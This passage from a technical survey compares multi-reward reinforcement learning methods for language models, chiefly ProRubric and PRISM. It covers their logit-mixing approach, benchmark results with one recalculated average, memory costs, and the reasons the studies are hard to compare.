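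ProRubric doesn't remove compensation between groups, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Appropriateness also stayed far below the untrained level. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the policy from learning much.

Training on a weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5. A language model must process the training prompts once to prepare the groups, but answering users requires no extra computation.

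### Separate policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, published in July, avoid combining the rewards before the update. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any of them. At each token, it adds the positive policies' logits with adjustable weights and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's logits:

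$$z = \sum_{k} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

In the 17 × 24 example, the correctness policy would learn to favour rollout B and the format policy would learn to favour C. PRISM therefore preserves information about which requirement each response met. A developer can also change the weight given to each policy after training. In a tool-calling test, the correctness, format and length policies each produced the best result on their own quality when given the largest weight.

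Adding logits can still produce a compromise. Suppose the correctness policy gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the format policy gives them 1%, 39% and 60%. With equal weights and no negative policy, the combined policy gives the second token a probability of 72%, although it is not the most likely token under either original policy.

The policies are also not fully separate. To save memory, they all share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Updates from every positive policy change the shared parameters, so conflicting rewards can still interfere there.

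Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO on science questions. The overall score averages accuracy, correct format and the share of answers with both, across two benchmarks:

| Model | Best other method | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 71.3 as published, 65.9 recalculated |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Most of the large gain on the first model came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, 81% of PRISM's answers were correctly formatted, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, but its accuracy was only 2.2 points higher than the best of theirs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the published GPQA average doesn't match the three figures it should summarise. Recalculating it reduces PRISM's lead from 8.0 points to 2.6.

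A tool-calling experiment came closer to isolating the effect of separate policies. When one shared positive policy replaced the separate ones, the two accuracy measures fell by 1.8 and 0.9 points, and correct format fell by 1.2 points. This suggests that separating the policies helps modestly.

PRISM's memory and computation grow with the number of rewards plus one, both in training and in use. With three rewards, it must run four policies for every token, although running them in parallel limits the delay. To use PRISM with a rubric of 17 criteria that change from prompt to prompt, developers would first have to sort the criteria into a few fixed classes.

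### Why the results are hard to compare

These methods can't be put in a single ranking because their baselines and tests differ too much. Qwen3-4B trained on a weighted sum scored 0.69 on HealthBench prompts in Lan and colleagues' experiments, but the equivalent of 0.32 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used different training data and judges. GDPO's results vary even more. It came second in several of PRISM's tests but did worse than no training in DVAO's.

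Most of the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Among the main comparisons of language models trained on rubrics, only those for DVAO, Focal Reward and PRISM leave out how much scores varied between training runs, so their gains of one or two points could be chance.

The main comparisons also measure the quality of answers, not their variety. Lan and colleagues tested their models at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always chooses its most likely token. This can't show whether a policy would give several legitimate answers when asked the same question repeatedly.
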